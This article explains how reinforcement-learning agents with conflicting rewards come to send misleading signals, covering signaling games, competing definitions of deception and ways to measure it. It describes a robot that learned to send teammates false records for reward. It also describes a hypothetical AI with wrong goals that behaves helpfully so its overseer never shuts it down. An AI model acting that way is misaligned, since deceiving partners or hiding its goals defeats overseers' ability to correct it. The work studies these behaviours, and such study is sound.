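# Deceptive communication learned by reinforcement-learning agents with conflicting rewards

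## How artificial agents learn to signal, and what conflicting rewards change

Software agents that learn by trial and error can develop signals to inform one another, and when their rewards conflict, some learn to send misleading ones. Blumenkamp and Prorok (2020), in *The Emergence of Adversarial Communication in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained six simulated robots to share the work of visiting every free cell of a grid, then replaced one with a robot trained to maximize only its own reward. That robot learned to send its teammates a false record of the cells it had covered, and it earned an average reward of 103.7, compared with 45.5 for a version that could not send messages.

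Its reward contained no term for deceiving anyone. Researchers in emergent communication study how such behavior can arise from reward alone, using agents that develop signaling codes during training, with no meanings fixed in advance. In most of this work, a sender observes something about the world and emits a signal, and a receiver sees only the signal and acts on it. Game theorists had analyzed this arrangement for decades before anyone ran it on neural networks, so the experimental results can be compared with their predictions.

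### Lewis's signaling game

The philosopher David Lewis described the simplest signaling game in 1969. One of two states is picked at random, each with probability one half. The sender sees the state and emits signal A or signal B. The receiver sees the signal and picks one of two acts. Act 1 is right in state 1 and act 2 is right in state 2. Both players get a reward of 1 if the act is right and 0 if it is wrong.

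The signals start out meaning nothing. Two arrangements succeed every time. In one, the sender uses A for state 1 and B for state 2, and the receiver answers A with act 1 and B with act 2. In the other, both players swap the letters. Lewis called each arrangement a signaling system. Neither is better, so A gets its meaning by convention. In the first system, A means state 1 only because the sender sends it in state 1 and the receiver responds with the act that suits state 1.

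Very simple learners can find such a code. Skyrms (2008), in *Signals*, models them with urns. The sender has one urn for each state, holding balls marked A and B, and the receiver has one urn for each signal, holding balls marked act 1 and act 2. Every urn might start, for example, with one ball of each kind. In each round the players draw from the relevant urns and do what the balls indicate. If the act is right, each player returns the ball and adds another of the same kind. Otherwise, each player just returns the ball.

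Suppose state 1 comes up first, the sender draws A, and the receiver draws act 1. The next time state 1 comes up, the chance of success has risen from 1/2 to 11/18. In state 2, A now leads to the right act only a third of the time, while B still does so half the time. The sender therefore tends to collect B balls in its state 2 urn, the receiver's B urn fills up with act 2 balls, and the chance result of the first round becomes a convention. Argiento, Pemantle, Skyrms and Volkov proved in 2008 that this process reaches a signaling system with probability one, even though the urns hold no representation of truth, intention or the other player.

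### Learning from reward

Reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, applies the same idea to much larger problems. The standard textbook is Sutton and Barto's *Reinforcement Learning* (2018). An agent observes a situation, takes an action and receives a number called the reward. Its policy assigns a probability to each action in each situation, and training changes the policy to raise the total reward. The agent also has to explore by sometimes taking actions that do not look best, because it learns nothing about actions it never takes.

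Two families of methods recur in the signaling studies. The first, Q-learning, keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the reward that action a will bring in situation s. After each round the agent moves the estimate for the action it took a small fraction of the way toward the reward it got. (In games with many steps, the target also includes the discounted value of the best action in the next situation.) For a sender the situation is the state and the action is a signal; for a receiver the situation is the signal and the action is an act. A common way to turn the estimates into choices is the softmax rule:

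$$P(a \mid s) = \frac{e^{Q(s,a)/\tau}}{\sum_{a'} e^{Q(s,a')/\tau}}$$

Actions with higher estimated values get higher probabilities, and lowering the temperature τ strengthens this preference. If a sender values signal A at 0.28 and signal B at 0.20, it sends A about 69% of the time at a temperature of 0.1, and almost always at 0.01. Experimenters often start with a high temperature to encourage exploration and lower it during training.

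Neural networks more often learn by the second method, policy gradient, which adjusts the network's weights θ directly:

$$g = \mathbb{E}\left[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid z)\,\hat{A}\right]$$

Here z is what the agent observed, a is the action it took, and π is its policy. The gradient term is the change to the weights that would make that action more probable. The method scales this change by the advantage Â, which measures how much better the outcome was than expected, and averages over many plays. Because Â is negative when the outcome was worse than expected, training makes actions that went badly less likely and those that went well more likely.

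In both methods, a signal affects the sender's reward only through what the receiver does next. Neither update has a term for whether the signal is true. The sender therefore drifts toward whichever signals, true or false, lead the receiver to actions that bring the sender more reward.

In their survey *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era*, Lazaridou and Baroni (2020) distinguish discrete channels, where agents exchange symbols, from continuous ones, where they exchange vectors of numbers. Error signals from the receiver's training can pass back through a continuous channel into the sender's network, which in effect makes the two agents one large network. This is convenient when the agents share a reward, but if their rewards conflict, the receiver's error signal would train the sender to serve the receiver, partly removing the conflict that the experimenter wanted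 to study. A discrete channel blocks these error signals, so each agent learns from its own reward.

### Common interest, partial conflict and zero-sum games

Lewis's game is a common-interest game, in which both players get the same reward. In a zero-sum game, at the other extreme, whatever one player gains the other loses. Partial conflict falls between the two: the players agree about some outcomes and disagree about others. The two-state game can represent all three cases if the receiver keeps its original reward and only the sender's changes. In the partial-conflict column below, the sender gets a bonus of 1.5 whenever the receiver picks act 1.

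| State and act | Receiver | Sender, common interest | Sender, partial conflict | Sender, zero-sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State 1, act 1 | 1 | 1 | 2.5 | −1 |
| State 1, act 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| State 2, act 1 | 0 | 0 | 1.5 | 0 |
| State 2, act 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |

Suppose the players have settled on a truthful code and the receiver acts on it. Under common interest, the sender gains nothing by departing from it. Under partial conflict, both players want act 1 in state 1, but in state 2 the sender earns 1.5 by sending the signal for state 1 and only 1 by telling the truth. In the zero-sum game, the sender does better by swapping the signals in both states. A difference in rewards does not always give the sender a reason to lie. If the bonus were 0.4, the sender would earn 0.4 from a false signal in state 2 and 1 from a truthful one, so the truthful code would hold.

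The code is so exposed because its signals are cheap talk. Following the economists Farrell and Rabin, Lazaridou and Baroni define cheap talk as signals that do not themselves reduce the sender's reward, do not bind the sender to anything, and cannot be verified by the receiver. A false signal can therefore affect the sender's reward only through the receiver's reaction.

The receiver's simplest reaction is to ignore the signals. When the signals are also unrelated to the state, game theorists call the outcome babbling. Babbling is always a Nash equilibrium of a cheap-talk game, meaning that neither player can gain by changing only its own behavior. The sender gains nothing by making signals informative if the receiver ignores them, and the receiver gains nothing by attending to signals that carry no information.

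This holds even when interests coincide completely. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, a monograph on the links between game theory and reinforcement learning, works through the common-interest game and finds that each player earns 0.5 on average by babbling and 1 with a working code. A training run that ends with an unused channel has still converged to an equilibrium, but the worse of the two kinds. If agents with conflicting rewards end up not communicating, the cause may be the conflict, or the learners may never have found a code. The experimenter needs a control run with shared rewards to tell the two apart.

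The economists Crawford and Sobel showed in 1982 that when there is a continuous range of states instead of two, a sender whose interests differ modestly from the receiver's can still convey coarse information.

### Frozen partners and co-learning

Whether a sender learns to mislead also depends on whether its partner is learning at the same time. Some experiments freeze the partner's policy while the sender trains against it, and others use co-learning, in which both agents keep adapting.

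In the partial-conflict column, suppose the receiver is frozen and trusts the truthful code. The sender averages 1.75 by telling the truth, but it soon learns that always sending the signal for state 1 earns 2.0, and the receiver's average drops from 1 to 0.5. An experimenter who stops here will report successful deception. If the receiver also learns, its estimates for the two acts drift toward the same value, because the signal for state 1 now arrives equally often in both states. A softmax receiver then ends up choosing more or less at random, and the sender's average falls to about 1.25, less than it earned by being truthful. The sender cannot easily recover, because any return to the truthful code would again make deception more rewarding.

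In the zero-sum game, a receiver that trains against a frozen, informative sender learns to read the sender's code and earns 1 in every round, while the sender loses 1. The experimenter finds an exploited sender and no deception only because the sender was frozen instead of the receiver.

Garrido-Merchán explains that when every other policy is fixed, the remaining learner faces a Markov decision process, a single-agent problem in which each action leads to outcomes with constant probabilities. Solving it gives the best response to one particular partner. When the partner learns too, those probabilities change, and the usual guarantee that Q-learning converges no longer applies. Convergence is especially uncertain in zero-sum games, where some standard learning dynamics circle the equilibrium indefinitely and converge only on average. A measurement taken at one moment may therefore show the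 sender temporarily ahead of the receiver, or the reverse.

Training against a frozen partner shows how far a sender can mislead a given receiver when the sender has time to study it, while co-learning shows whether the sender can keep misleading a receiver that adjusts. In Blumenkamp and Prorok's experiment, the self-interested robot earned 103.7 with the other five robots frozen. When those five resumed training, its reward fell to 32.9, less than it had earned with no messages at all. Blumenkamp and Prorok left joint optimization of both sides to future work, so the lower figure reflects only the team's first response, and the experiment doesn't show where a longer contest would end.

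### The early experiments and the belief in cooperation

Simulations of emerging signals are older than deep learning. In 1991, Werner and Dyer evolved small neural networks in a population of simulated animals, in which females learned to guide males toward them with signals. Boldt and Mortensen (2024), in *A Review of the Applications of Deep Learning-Based Emergent Communication*, date the arrival of deep reinforcement learning in the field to 2016 and 2017. In 2016, Foerster, Assael, de Freitas and Whiteson trained teams of agents to communicate over discrete and continuous channels. In an influential 2017 study, Lazaridou and colleagues showed a sender two photographs, one marked as the target, and let it send a single symbol to a receiver that had to pick the target. The agents learned to do this with no feedback except whether they had succeeded.

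When Bouchacourt and Baroni repeated the experiment and replaced the photographs with random noise at test time, the agents did nearly as well as before. They had apparently been comparing shallow visual features of the two images rather than naming objects such as dogs or cars. Even when agents fully cooperate, their signals may not have meanings a person would recognize, which makes it harder to establish that a signal is false.

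Nearly all of this early work gave the agents a shared reward, and Brandizzi (2023), in *Towards More Human-like AI Communication*, still defines the field as learning to communicate in order "to solve collaborative tasks". The few experiments with self-interested agents seemed to justify this focus on cooperation. In *Emergent Communication through Negotiation*, Cao, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018) found that self-interested agents bargaining over goods could not make effective use of a cheap-talk channel, while agents rewarded for the joint outcome could. They took this as "suggesting that cooperation is necessary for language to emerge". Jaques and colleagues (2019) reported similar failures in games where individual and collective rewards conflict.

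That conclusion went further than the evidence, because two sets of failures under particular training conditions cannot show that communication requires cooperation. Crawford and Sobel's result gives a reason to expect some communication between agents whose interests partly overlap. *Emergent Communication under Competition* (2021) describes a modified sender–receiver game in which the degree of competition varies. Agents using standard learning algorithms learned to communicate in this game, in proportion to how closely their interests aligned. The paper also distinguishes communication from manipulation, a distinction the field had hardly needed while every agent shared one reward.

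## When a learned signal counts as deceptive

Researchers need a definition of deception to tell manipulation from communication, but the everyday definition, intentionally causing someone to have a false belief, fits learned codes badly. A sender trained by Q-learning has a table of estimated values, and it is unclear whether anything in the table amounts to an intention. The receiver may have nothing that amounts to a belief. Fallis and Lewis, in *Toward a Formal Analysis of Deceptive Signaling*, argue that the definition is too narrow even for people. A big bet in poker can deceive an opponent without convincing him that the bettor's hand is strong, if it creates enough doubt to make him fold.

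Signals in Lewis's game get their meaning only from use, so if a sender starts sending signal A in state 2 as well as state 1, it may be lying, or A may now mean something broader. Davis (2020), in *Maybe Lying Can't Exist?!*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, imagines a speaker who says "dog" while pointing at a dog four times out of five and at a tree the fifth time. A child could conclude that the speaker lies a fifth of the time, or that "dog" means a dog with probability 0.8 and a tree with probability 0.2. If use alone fixes meaning, the child can always choose the probabilistic reading, so no signal is ever false.

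### Skyrms's definition

The philosopher Brian Skyrms avoids both problems by defining deception through probabilities. Skyrms measures the information in a signal by how far it changes the probabilities of the states. The information that signal m carries in favor of state s is

$$\log_2 P(s \mid m) - \log_2 P(s)$$

which is positive if the signal makes the state more likely and negative if it makes the state less likely. A signal misleads if it lowers the probability of the true state or raises the probability of a false one. Skyrms calls it deception when the sender does this systematically and it "benefits the sender at the expense of the receiver". He measures the benefit and the expense against what each player would have earned if the receiver had known the true state.

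The benefit clause takes the place of intention in the everyday definition, because the benefit explains why the misleading signal keeps occurring. For a reinforcement learner, the benefit is a reward that makes the signal more frequent. A faulty sender may also mislead its receiver now and then, but no reward makes those errors more frequent.

Suppose two states are equally likely. The receiver earns 1 for matching its act to the state, and the sender earns 1 whenever the receiver picks act 1. The sender sends signal 1 every time the state is 1 and also in half of the cases of state 2. In the remaining cases it sends signal 2. Signal 1 then goes out in three quarters of all rounds, and

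$$P(\text{state 1} \mid \text{signal 1}) = \frac{1/2}{1/2 + 1/4} = \frac{2}{3}$$

The receiver does best to answer signal 1 with act 1 and signal 2 with act 2. When the sender uses signal 1 in state 2, the probability of the true state falls from 1/2 to 1/3. The sender earns 1 instead of 0 and the receiver earns 0 instead of 1, so the signal is deceptive here. Although this happens in a quarter of all rounds, the receiver still benefits from listening to the sender, because it chooses the right act in 3/4 of rounds, compared with 1/2 if it ignored the signals.

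More generally, if the sender lies in a fraction q of state 2 cases, the probability of state 2 after signal 1 is q/(1 + q), and the receiver is right with probability 1 − q/2. Each lie misleads most when lies are rare. At q = 0.1, a lie lowers the probability of the true state from 50% to about 9%. At q = 1, both states still have probability 1/2 after signal 1, so the receiver can only guess. By Skyrms's definition, the signal then no longer misleads, because it doesn't change any probabilities.

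These figures apply to a receiver that has adjusted to the sender's habits, which a frozen receiver cannot do. To apply the definition to trained agents, an experimenter has to choose whether to calculate the probabilities from the sender's current policy or from the policy the receiver trained against. When the agents learn together, the two sets of probabilities can differ at any moment.

### Fallis and Lewis's objection

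Fallis and Lewis accept that a deceptive signal is a misleading signal that benefits its sender, but they think Skyrms gets the details of both parts wrong. They start from one of his games, which has three equally likely states. Each cell gives the sender's reward and then the receiver's.

| | Act 1 | Act 2 | Act 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| State 1 | 2, 10 | 0, 0 | 10, 8 |
| State 2 | 0, 0 | 2, 10 | 10, 8 |
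| State 3 | 0, 0 | 10, 10 | 0, 0 |

The receiver does best when it knows exactly which state holds. The sender does better if the receiver can't tell states 1 and 2 apart and so chooses act 3. The sender can bring this about by sending signal 1 in both of those states and signal 2 in state 3. After signal 1, act 3 earns the receiver a certain 8, while act 1 or act 2 would earn 5 on average.

Skyrms counts signal 1 as deceptive here when the true state is 2, because it raises the probability of state 1 from 1/3 to 1/2 and benefits the sender at the receiver's expense. The sender earns 10 instead of 2, and the receiver 8 instead of 10. Fallis and Lewis point out that the signal also raises the probability of the true state from 1/3 to 1/2. They compare it to a shell game with a ball under one of three cups. A player who finds the third cup empty now gives each of the other two a probability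 of 1/2. One of those is also empty, but the player has learned something and nobody has misled him.

Fallis and Lewis instead ask whether the signal makes the whole set of probabilities less accurate. Philosophers disagree about how to measure accuracy, but Fallis and Lewis argue that the receiver in this game ends up better informed by every proposed measure, so signal 1 does not mislead. Fallis had used the same reasoning in *Skyrms on the Possibility of Universal Deception* (2015) against Skyrms's claim that a sender could deceive with every signal it sends.

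A mixed version of the code does count as deceptive by Fallis and Lewis's standard. Suppose the sender uses signal 1 in 7/9 of the cases of state 1 and 2/9 of the cases of state 2, signal 2 in the remaining cases of both states, and signal 3 in state 3. If signal 1 arrives in state 2, the probability of the true state falls from 1/3 to 2/9, while the probability of state 1 rises to 7/9. The code is a Nash equilibrium in which the sender earns its maximum of 10 in every state, so the misleading signal is not a mistake.

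The choice of accuracy measure can affect whether a signal counts as deceptive. A reader of Davis's essay described a seeker looking for an object that is equally likely to be north, south, east or west. Two thirds of witnesses tell the truth, and one third are hostile and point in the opposite direction. When a hostile witness says "south" about an object in the north, the probability of south rises from 1/4 to 2/3, and the seeker walks the wrong way. But the probability of north also rises, from 1/4 to 1/3. The logarithmic rule depends only on the probability of the true state, so it scores the seeker as better informed. The Brier rule adds up the squared errors over all four directions and scores the seeker as worse informed, because the total rises from 0.75 to 0.89. The Brier rule seems to give the right answer, since the seeker's decision depends on all four probabilities.

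Fallis and Lewis also object to Skyrms's baseline for the sender's benefit. In another of their games, a misleading signal earns the sender 4, when it would have earned 0 if the receiver had known the state, so the sender benefits by Skyrms's standard. But the sender averages 4.5 in that state, and another available signal, which misleads nobody, would have earned it 12. Under the replicator dynamics, the standard model of evolution in games, strategies that earn less than average become rarer. Policy-gradient training would have a similar effect, because the misleading signal has a negative advantage. Fallis and Lewis conclude that the sender may be sending the misleading signal by mistake.

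They also drop the requirement that the deception harm the receiver. People tell white lies for the listener's own good, and harm to the receiver doesn't help explain why the sender keeps misleading. Under the remaining definition, a signal is deceptive if it misleads the receiver and the sender sends it because it benefits from misleading them. This suits trained agents well, because an experimenter can check whether the reward from misleading maintains the behavior.

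### Meaning borrowed from cooperation

Under the accuracy test, a signal can stop counting as deceptive once its victims adapt to it, an awkward consequence that Fallis and Lewis accept. Female fireflies of the genus *Photuris* imitate the mating flashes of another genus, *Photinus*, and eat the males that respond. When the imitation was new, it made a mate seem far more likely than a predator. Davis uses invented figures to show what happens once the males have adapted. Before any flash, a patch of forest holds a mate with probability 1/3, a predator with 1/6, and nothing with 1/2. After a flash, the probabilities are 2/3 for a mate and 1/3 for a predator. The flash has doubled the probability of a predator, so the male is better informed even when a predator sends it. Fallis and Lewis conclude that the predator is sneaky but no longer deceptive.

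Skyrms and Barrett (2019), in *Propositional content in signals*, keep the word "deceptive" for such cases by separating what a signal means from the information it carries. On their account, a signal gets its meaning from the situations in which sender and receiver have a common interest. "Wolf" would still mean wolf if the false cries of the boy who cries wolf outnumbered the true ones, because the word does not get its meaning from him. The *Photinus* flash likewise means that a *Photinus* female is ready to mate, so a predator that sends it is sending a false signal.

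They also simulated learners that come to lie in this sense, modeled on capuchin monkeys that give false alarm calls to steal food. A sender and a receiver with urns first played a million rounds of Lewis's game with two states, "predator" and "no predator". They usually settled on a code. The sender then gained a second module, which could pass on the usual signal or send the predator signal whether or not there was a predator. In half of the rounds without a predator, the sender had a safe chance to steal food and earned a reward if the receiver fled. In all other rounds, both players gained only if the receiver's act matched the state.

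Over another million rounds, with all the urns still updating, the sender's success rate at lying when it had a safe chance was 0.896, and the code typically survived. If the sender takes every safe chance, a third of all alarms are false, as in the two-state example above, and the receiver can be right at most three quarters of the time. In 97% of runs, its accuracy came close to that limit. Lying stayed at this level because the sender had a reason to lie in only half of the rounds without a predator. When safe chances were much more common, the lies eventually destroyed the meaning of the signals.

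This approach works for agents that cooperated before their interests diverged, as Blumenkamp and Prorok's robots did. If agents have had conflicting rewards from the start and never face a situation of common interest, their signals have no cooperative use that could define their meaning. Skyrms and Barrett acknowledge that their proposal does not cover such cases.

### Judging the whole code

In *Deception as Cooperation*, Martínez argues that signals should not be judged one at a time. He treats the sender and receiver as the two ends of a communication channel. The sender encodes states as signals, and the receiver decodes signals into acts. Both players care only about which acts follow which states, so any one signal matters to them only for its effect on that pairing.

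To make his case, Martínez constructs a code for Skyrms's three-state game that is halfway between the best outcome for the sender and the best outcome for the receiver. In state 1 the receiver takes act 3 70% of the time and act 1 otherwise. In state 2 it takes act 2 70% of the time and act 3 otherwise, and in state 3 it always takes act 2. The sender averages 7.33 and the receiver 9.33. A neutral designer might well choose such a compromise. But the signal that leads to act 3 is sent 30% of the time in state 2, where it lowers the probability of the true state from 0.33 to 0.30 and benefits the sender. It is therefore deceptive by Skyrms's definition, and it is also misleading by all three accuracy rules he checks.

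Fallis and Lewis's examples also support him. They call the mixed code deceptive and the code that blurs states 1 and 2 not deceptive. But under both codes the receiver takes act 3 in states 1 and 2 and act 2 in state 3, so each player gets the same payoff in a given state under either code. The mixed code carries more information, since a receiver who ignored the difference between its first two signals would still learn everything the other code conveys.

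In his reply, *Comment on "Deception as Cooperation"* (2021), Davis grants that different agents want different things from a shared code, but he still distinguishes signals optimized to reflect the world from signals optimized to control what others do. His example is a health agency that advises the public against buying masks because it wants to save them for doctors. The advice may produce good outcomes, but it still misleads people who take it as a description of how to avoid infection. A commenter added that such a sender depends on others using the same words honestly, because otherwise nobody would listen.

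Learned codes face a further difficulty because, as Martínez notes, none of the fair compromises in this game is a Nash equilibrium. The sender would earn more by sending the signal for act 3 more often in state 2, and a sender trained on its own reward would tend to do so. Martínez's compromise shows that a misleading signal can be part of a fair arrangement, but two separately rewarded learners have no reason to keep to it. The stable outcomes favor one side. In the receiver's favorite equilibrium, for example, the sender averages only 4.67 and the receiver gets its maximum of 10. Martínez argues that if the sender manipulates the receiver in the opposite case, then the receiver manipulates the sender in this one, since the receiver can grant or refuse acts.

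### Withholding information

A sender can also keep the receiver ignorant without sending anything false. Fallis and Lewis call this keeping someone in the dark and distinguish it from deception, though they note that some researchers do not. Ward, Toni and Belardinelli (2022) count it as deception in *A Causal Perspective on AI Deception in Games*, which defines deception by acts instead of beliefs. Roughly, a sender has an incentive to deceive if it gains by influencing the receiver's act through what it reveals or conceals, and the receiver would have acted differently had it observed the truth. By this standard, blurring states 1 and 2 in Skyrms's game is deceptive, because a receiver that saw state 1 would have picked act 1.

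The main example from Ward and colleagues is an AI system that is equally likely to share its human overseer's goals or not. The overseer wants to shut down only a system with the wrong goals. Both kinds of system lose 10 points if shut down and gain 10 if not, while the choice of whether to help is worth only 1 point. Both kinds therefore always help, so the overseer cannot tell them apart, and in the equilibrium that Ward and colleagues analyze, the overseer never shuts either down. The system's behavior doesn't change the overseer's estimate of whether it has the right goals, so the behavior isn't misleading by Fallis and Lewis's test. Ward and colleagues count it as deception because an overseer who knew the truth would shut down the half with the wrong goals.

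The definition is broad enough to cover a system that blocks a report it has not read, and one whose predictions are accurate but too technical for a person to understand. According to Ward and colleagues, this breadth allows strong guarantees that a system is not deceptive, but it also groups together behavior that other definitions distinguish.

Some omissions mislead even on the narrower definition. Suppose signal 1 in the two-state example is silence, and the sender is silent whenever all is well and in half of the cases in which something is wrong. Silence then raises the probability that all is well from 1/2 to 2/3, so a sender that stays silent about a fault misleads its receiver just as a false report would. If the sender is always silent, the receiver learns nothing from the silence and is not misled. Researchers who measure silence in language models therefore also need to know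 what silence normally indicates.

### Measuring deception in trained agents

Experimenters rarely compute any of these definitions directly. A common starting point is mutual information, the average amount by which a signal reduces uncertainty about the state:

$$I(S;M) = \sum_{s,m} P(s,m)\,\log_2 \frac{P(s,m)}{P(s)\,P(m)}$$

In the two-state example, the mutual information between state and message is 1 bit for a truthful sender, 0.31 bits for one that lies half the time in state 2, and 0 for one that always lies in state 2. It measures information transfer regardless of who benefits, as the codes for the three-state game show.

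| Code in the three-state game | Mutual information (bits) | Sender's average | Receiver's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| No signals | 0 | 4 | 6.67 |
| States 1 and 2 share a signal (best for the sender) | 0.92 | 10 | 8.67 |
| Mixed signals in states 1 and 2 | 1.08 | 10 | 8.67 |
| Halfway compromise | 0.74 | 7.33 | 9.33 |
| States 2 and 3 share a signal (best for the receiver) | 0.92 | 4.67 | 10 |

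The code that is best for the sender and the code that is best for the receiver have the same mutual information, 0.92 bits. The fairest code has the least of any code that uses signals. Mutual information can be below its maximum, here 1.58 bits, because the sender withholds something or because the agents fail to learn a full code, so a low value alone does not show omission.

A positive value may not even mean that the agents are communicating. In *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication*, Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019) trained pairs of neural networks on games with partly conflicting rewards, which they redrew every round. The agents exchanged messages and then acted. In games with two actions each, the mutual information between an agent's message and its own next action was 0.202. When the experimenters replaced every message with a random one before the partner saw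 it, the figure was 0.198. The messages could not have been of any use, but the correlation remained because one network produced both the messages and the actions. With separate networks, the mutual information fell to 0.028.

Lowe and colleagues distinguish positive signaling, where messages relate to what the sender observes or does, from positive listening, where messages change what the receiver does. They propose measuring listening by the causal influence of communication, which is how much the receiver's action probabilities shift when only the message changes. In their trained agents, changing the message had almost no effect in 89% of the games with two actions and in 99.9% of those with eight. Lazaridou and Baroni describe a related use of causal influence, in which agents earn extra reward if silencing their channel would change what others do. Lowe and colleagues advise against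 testing for communication by removing the channel after training, because a neural network may fail on unfamiliar input even if the messages carried nothing useful.

Causal influence shows whether a receiver can be misled, but it does not distinguish honest influence from deception. In the two-state example, swapping signal 1 for signal 2 changes the receiver's act every time, whether the sender is truthful or lies half the time in state 2. Measuring causal influence also misses facts the sender never mentions, because the experimenter has no message about them to change.

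Some experiments with competing neural networks add a test of mutual benefit, in which both agents must do better than they would without communication. This test catches a sender that gains purely at the receiver's expense, but not deception within a code that is useful overall. In the two-state example, both players average 0.5 if a receiver without signals guesses evenly. When the sender lies in half of the cases of state 2, both average 0.75, so the code passes. A fully truthful code fails because the sender still earns only 0.5. The result also depends on the baseline. A receiver without signals also averages 0.5 by always picking act 1, but the sender then already earns 1, so no code can pass the test.

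Omission also meets the test for deception. In the three-state game, using the same signal for states 1 and 2 raises the sender's average from 4 to 10 and the receiver's from 6.67 to 8.67. The receiver loses only relative to the 10 it would earn if it knew the state.

Detecting exploitation of the sender requires a different comparison. In the zero-sum game with a frozen, informative sender, mutual information is a full bit and changing the signal always changes the receiver's act. Both measures therefore indicate excellent communication, even though the sender loses by it. The code fails the mutual-benefit test, but so does a code that helps the sender and harms the receiver. An experimenter has to report each agent's gain or loss separately to show which one benefited from the signals.

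## What game theory and evolutionary models predict

Crawford and Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982) provides a benchmark for the measured amount of information a trained code carries when sender and receiver partly agree. In the model, the state is a number that only the sender knows, and the receiver's act is a number on the same scale. The conflict of interest can therefore also be expressed as a number, the bias b.

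In the simplest version, the state ω is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The receiver wants its act a to equal the state, the sender wants it to be higher by b, and each loses the square of the distance by which the act misses its target:

$$U_R = -(a-\omega)^2 \qquad\qquad U_S = -(a-\omega-b)^2$$

The sender is like a financial adviser who knows how much a client should invest and always wants the client to invest a little more than that. If the sender's bias b is 0.1 and the state is 0.5, the receiver wants an act of 0.5 and the sender wants 0.6.

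### Why exact reports fail and vague ones survive

If the sender reports the exact state and the receiver believes it, the sender can gain by exaggerating. In state 0.5 it can report 0.6 and get the act it wants, while the receiver loses 0.01. A receiver that notices the pattern subtracts 0.1 from every report. The sender then loses 0.01, so it starts adding 0.2. Whatever correction the receiver applies, the sender gains by exaggerating 0.1 beyond it, so exact reports cannot be part of a Nash equilibrium for any bias b above zero. If reports cannot exceed 1, the exaggeration also destroys information, because a sender that adds 0.2 reports every state above 0.8 as 1.

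A vague code can survive because the sender can't use it to exaggerate slightly. Suppose the sender prefers an act that exceeds the state by b = 0.1, and there are only two messages, "low" and "high", which the receiver answers with acts of 0.15 and 0.65. In state 0.2 the sender would prefer an act of 0.3. The act for "low" is 0.15 below that and the act for "high" is 0.35 above it, so the sender says "low".

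The boundaries between messages have to fall in particular places. At a boundary t the sender must be indifferent between the two neighboring messages, because otherwise senders just to one side of it would switch. Its target, t + b, must therefore lie halfway between the two acts. The receiver knows only which interval the state is in, and it does best by choosing the midpoint. If the intervals run from t₀ to t₁ and from t₁ to t₂, then

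$$t_1 + b = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{t_0+t_1}{2} + \frac{t_1+t_2}{2}\right)$$

which rearranges to

$$t_2 - t_1 = (t_1 - t_0) + 4b$$

Each interval is 4b longer than the one below it. If the intervals were equal, a sender at the boundary between two of them would prefer the upper message, because the sender's target lies above the boundary. Lengthening the upper interval moves its midpoint further from that target, until the sender no longer prefers the upper message. Messages about high states must therefore be vaguer than messages about low ones.

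The lengths must also add up to 1. Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026), in *Truthful AI Advisors*, who use this model as a benchmark for language models, show that with N intervals the lowest one has length

$$\ell_1 = \frac{1 - 2bN(N-1)}{N}$$

A code with N intervals is possible only if its lowest interval has positive length. For b = 0.1 and N = 2, that length is 0.3, so the second interval has length 0.7 and the receiver's acts are 0.15 and 0.65. A sender in state 0.3, where the intervals meet, wants 0.4, which is 0.25 from either act. With three intervals, the lowest would have negative length, so two is the maximum.

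A receiver that picks the midpoint of an interval of length ℓ has an average squared error of ℓ²/12, and the state falls in that interval with probability ℓ. The receiver's expected loss is therefore the sum of ℓ³/12 over all intervals. For intervals of length 0.3 and 0.7, this is (0.027 + 0.343)/12, or about 0.031. Under babbling, there is one interval of length 1 and the loss is 1/12, or about 0.083, so two vague messages reduce the receiver's loss by 63%.

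A two-interval equilibrium exists only when b is below 1/4. At b = 1/4, the boundary between the intervals is at 0, and the two acts would be 0 and 0.5. Even a sender in the lowest state wants 0.25 and is indifferent between them, so no sender strictly prefers to say "low". When b is 1/4 or more, babbling is the only equilibrium.

| Bias b | Largest number of intervals | Information in the signal (bits) | Receiver's loss |
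|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 2.55 | 0.003 |
| 0.04 | 4 | 1.53 | 0.013 |
| 0.08 | 3 | 1.01 | 0.026 |
| 0.10 | 2 | 0.88 | 0.031 |
| 0.12 | 2 | 0.83 | 0.035 |
| 0.20 | 2 | 0.47 | 0.061 |
| 0.25 or more | 1 | 0 | 0.083 |

As b increases, the number of intervals drops in steps, but the information and the loss change smoothly because an interval shrinks to nothing before it disappears. At b = 0.08, the lowest of the three intervals is only 0.013 wide. A learner would encounter it about once in 75 rounds, so it might never learn a word for it. It is therefore safer to compare a trained code's information or loss with theory than to count its intervals.

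### The sender's own loss

The sender does badly in this game as well. If the receiver picks the average state for each signal, its errors cancel out, so the sender cannot raise the acts on average, whatever code it uses. The sender's loss is therefore always the receiver's loss plus b². With b = 0.1, the sender loses 0.093 under babbling, 0.041 with two intervals, and 0.01 if the receiver knows the state. The sender would gain by committing to honesty in advance, but once it sees the state it has a reason to break the commitment, and cheap talk provides no way to enforce it.

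Neither of the two-interval messages is false in the ordinary sense. "High" rules out only false states and makes every remaining state more probable, including the true one, so it isn't misleading by Fallis and Lewis's standard. By Skyrms's definition, however, the signal is deceptive in 35% of cases, because the receiver's act is closer to the sender's target than the act it would choose if it knew the state. This happens with "high" in states between 0.45 and 0.65 and with "low" in states below 0.15. In this game, the sender's stable response to a partial conflict is to send vague messages.

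For b = 0.01 there are seven equilibria, one for each number of intervals from one to seven. Crawford and Sobel show, under further assumptions, that the one with the most intervals is the best for both players before the sender learns the state. If the players coordinate on it, the receiver does better as their preferences get closer. But nothing in the model makes them coordinate. (Their proof that equilibria take this form contained errors, which Kono and Kandori (2021), in a *Corrigendum* to the paper, repaired. The theorem itself stands.)

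### From equilibria to populations

Evolutionary models address the question of which equilibrium, if any, the players reach. Most of them use the replicator dynamics. Take a large population of senders, in which a share xᵢ uses strategy sᵢ, and a large population of receivers with shares y. The share of each sender strategy changes at the rate

$$\dot{x}_i = x_i\left[\pi(s_i, y) - \bar{\pi}(x, y)\right]$$

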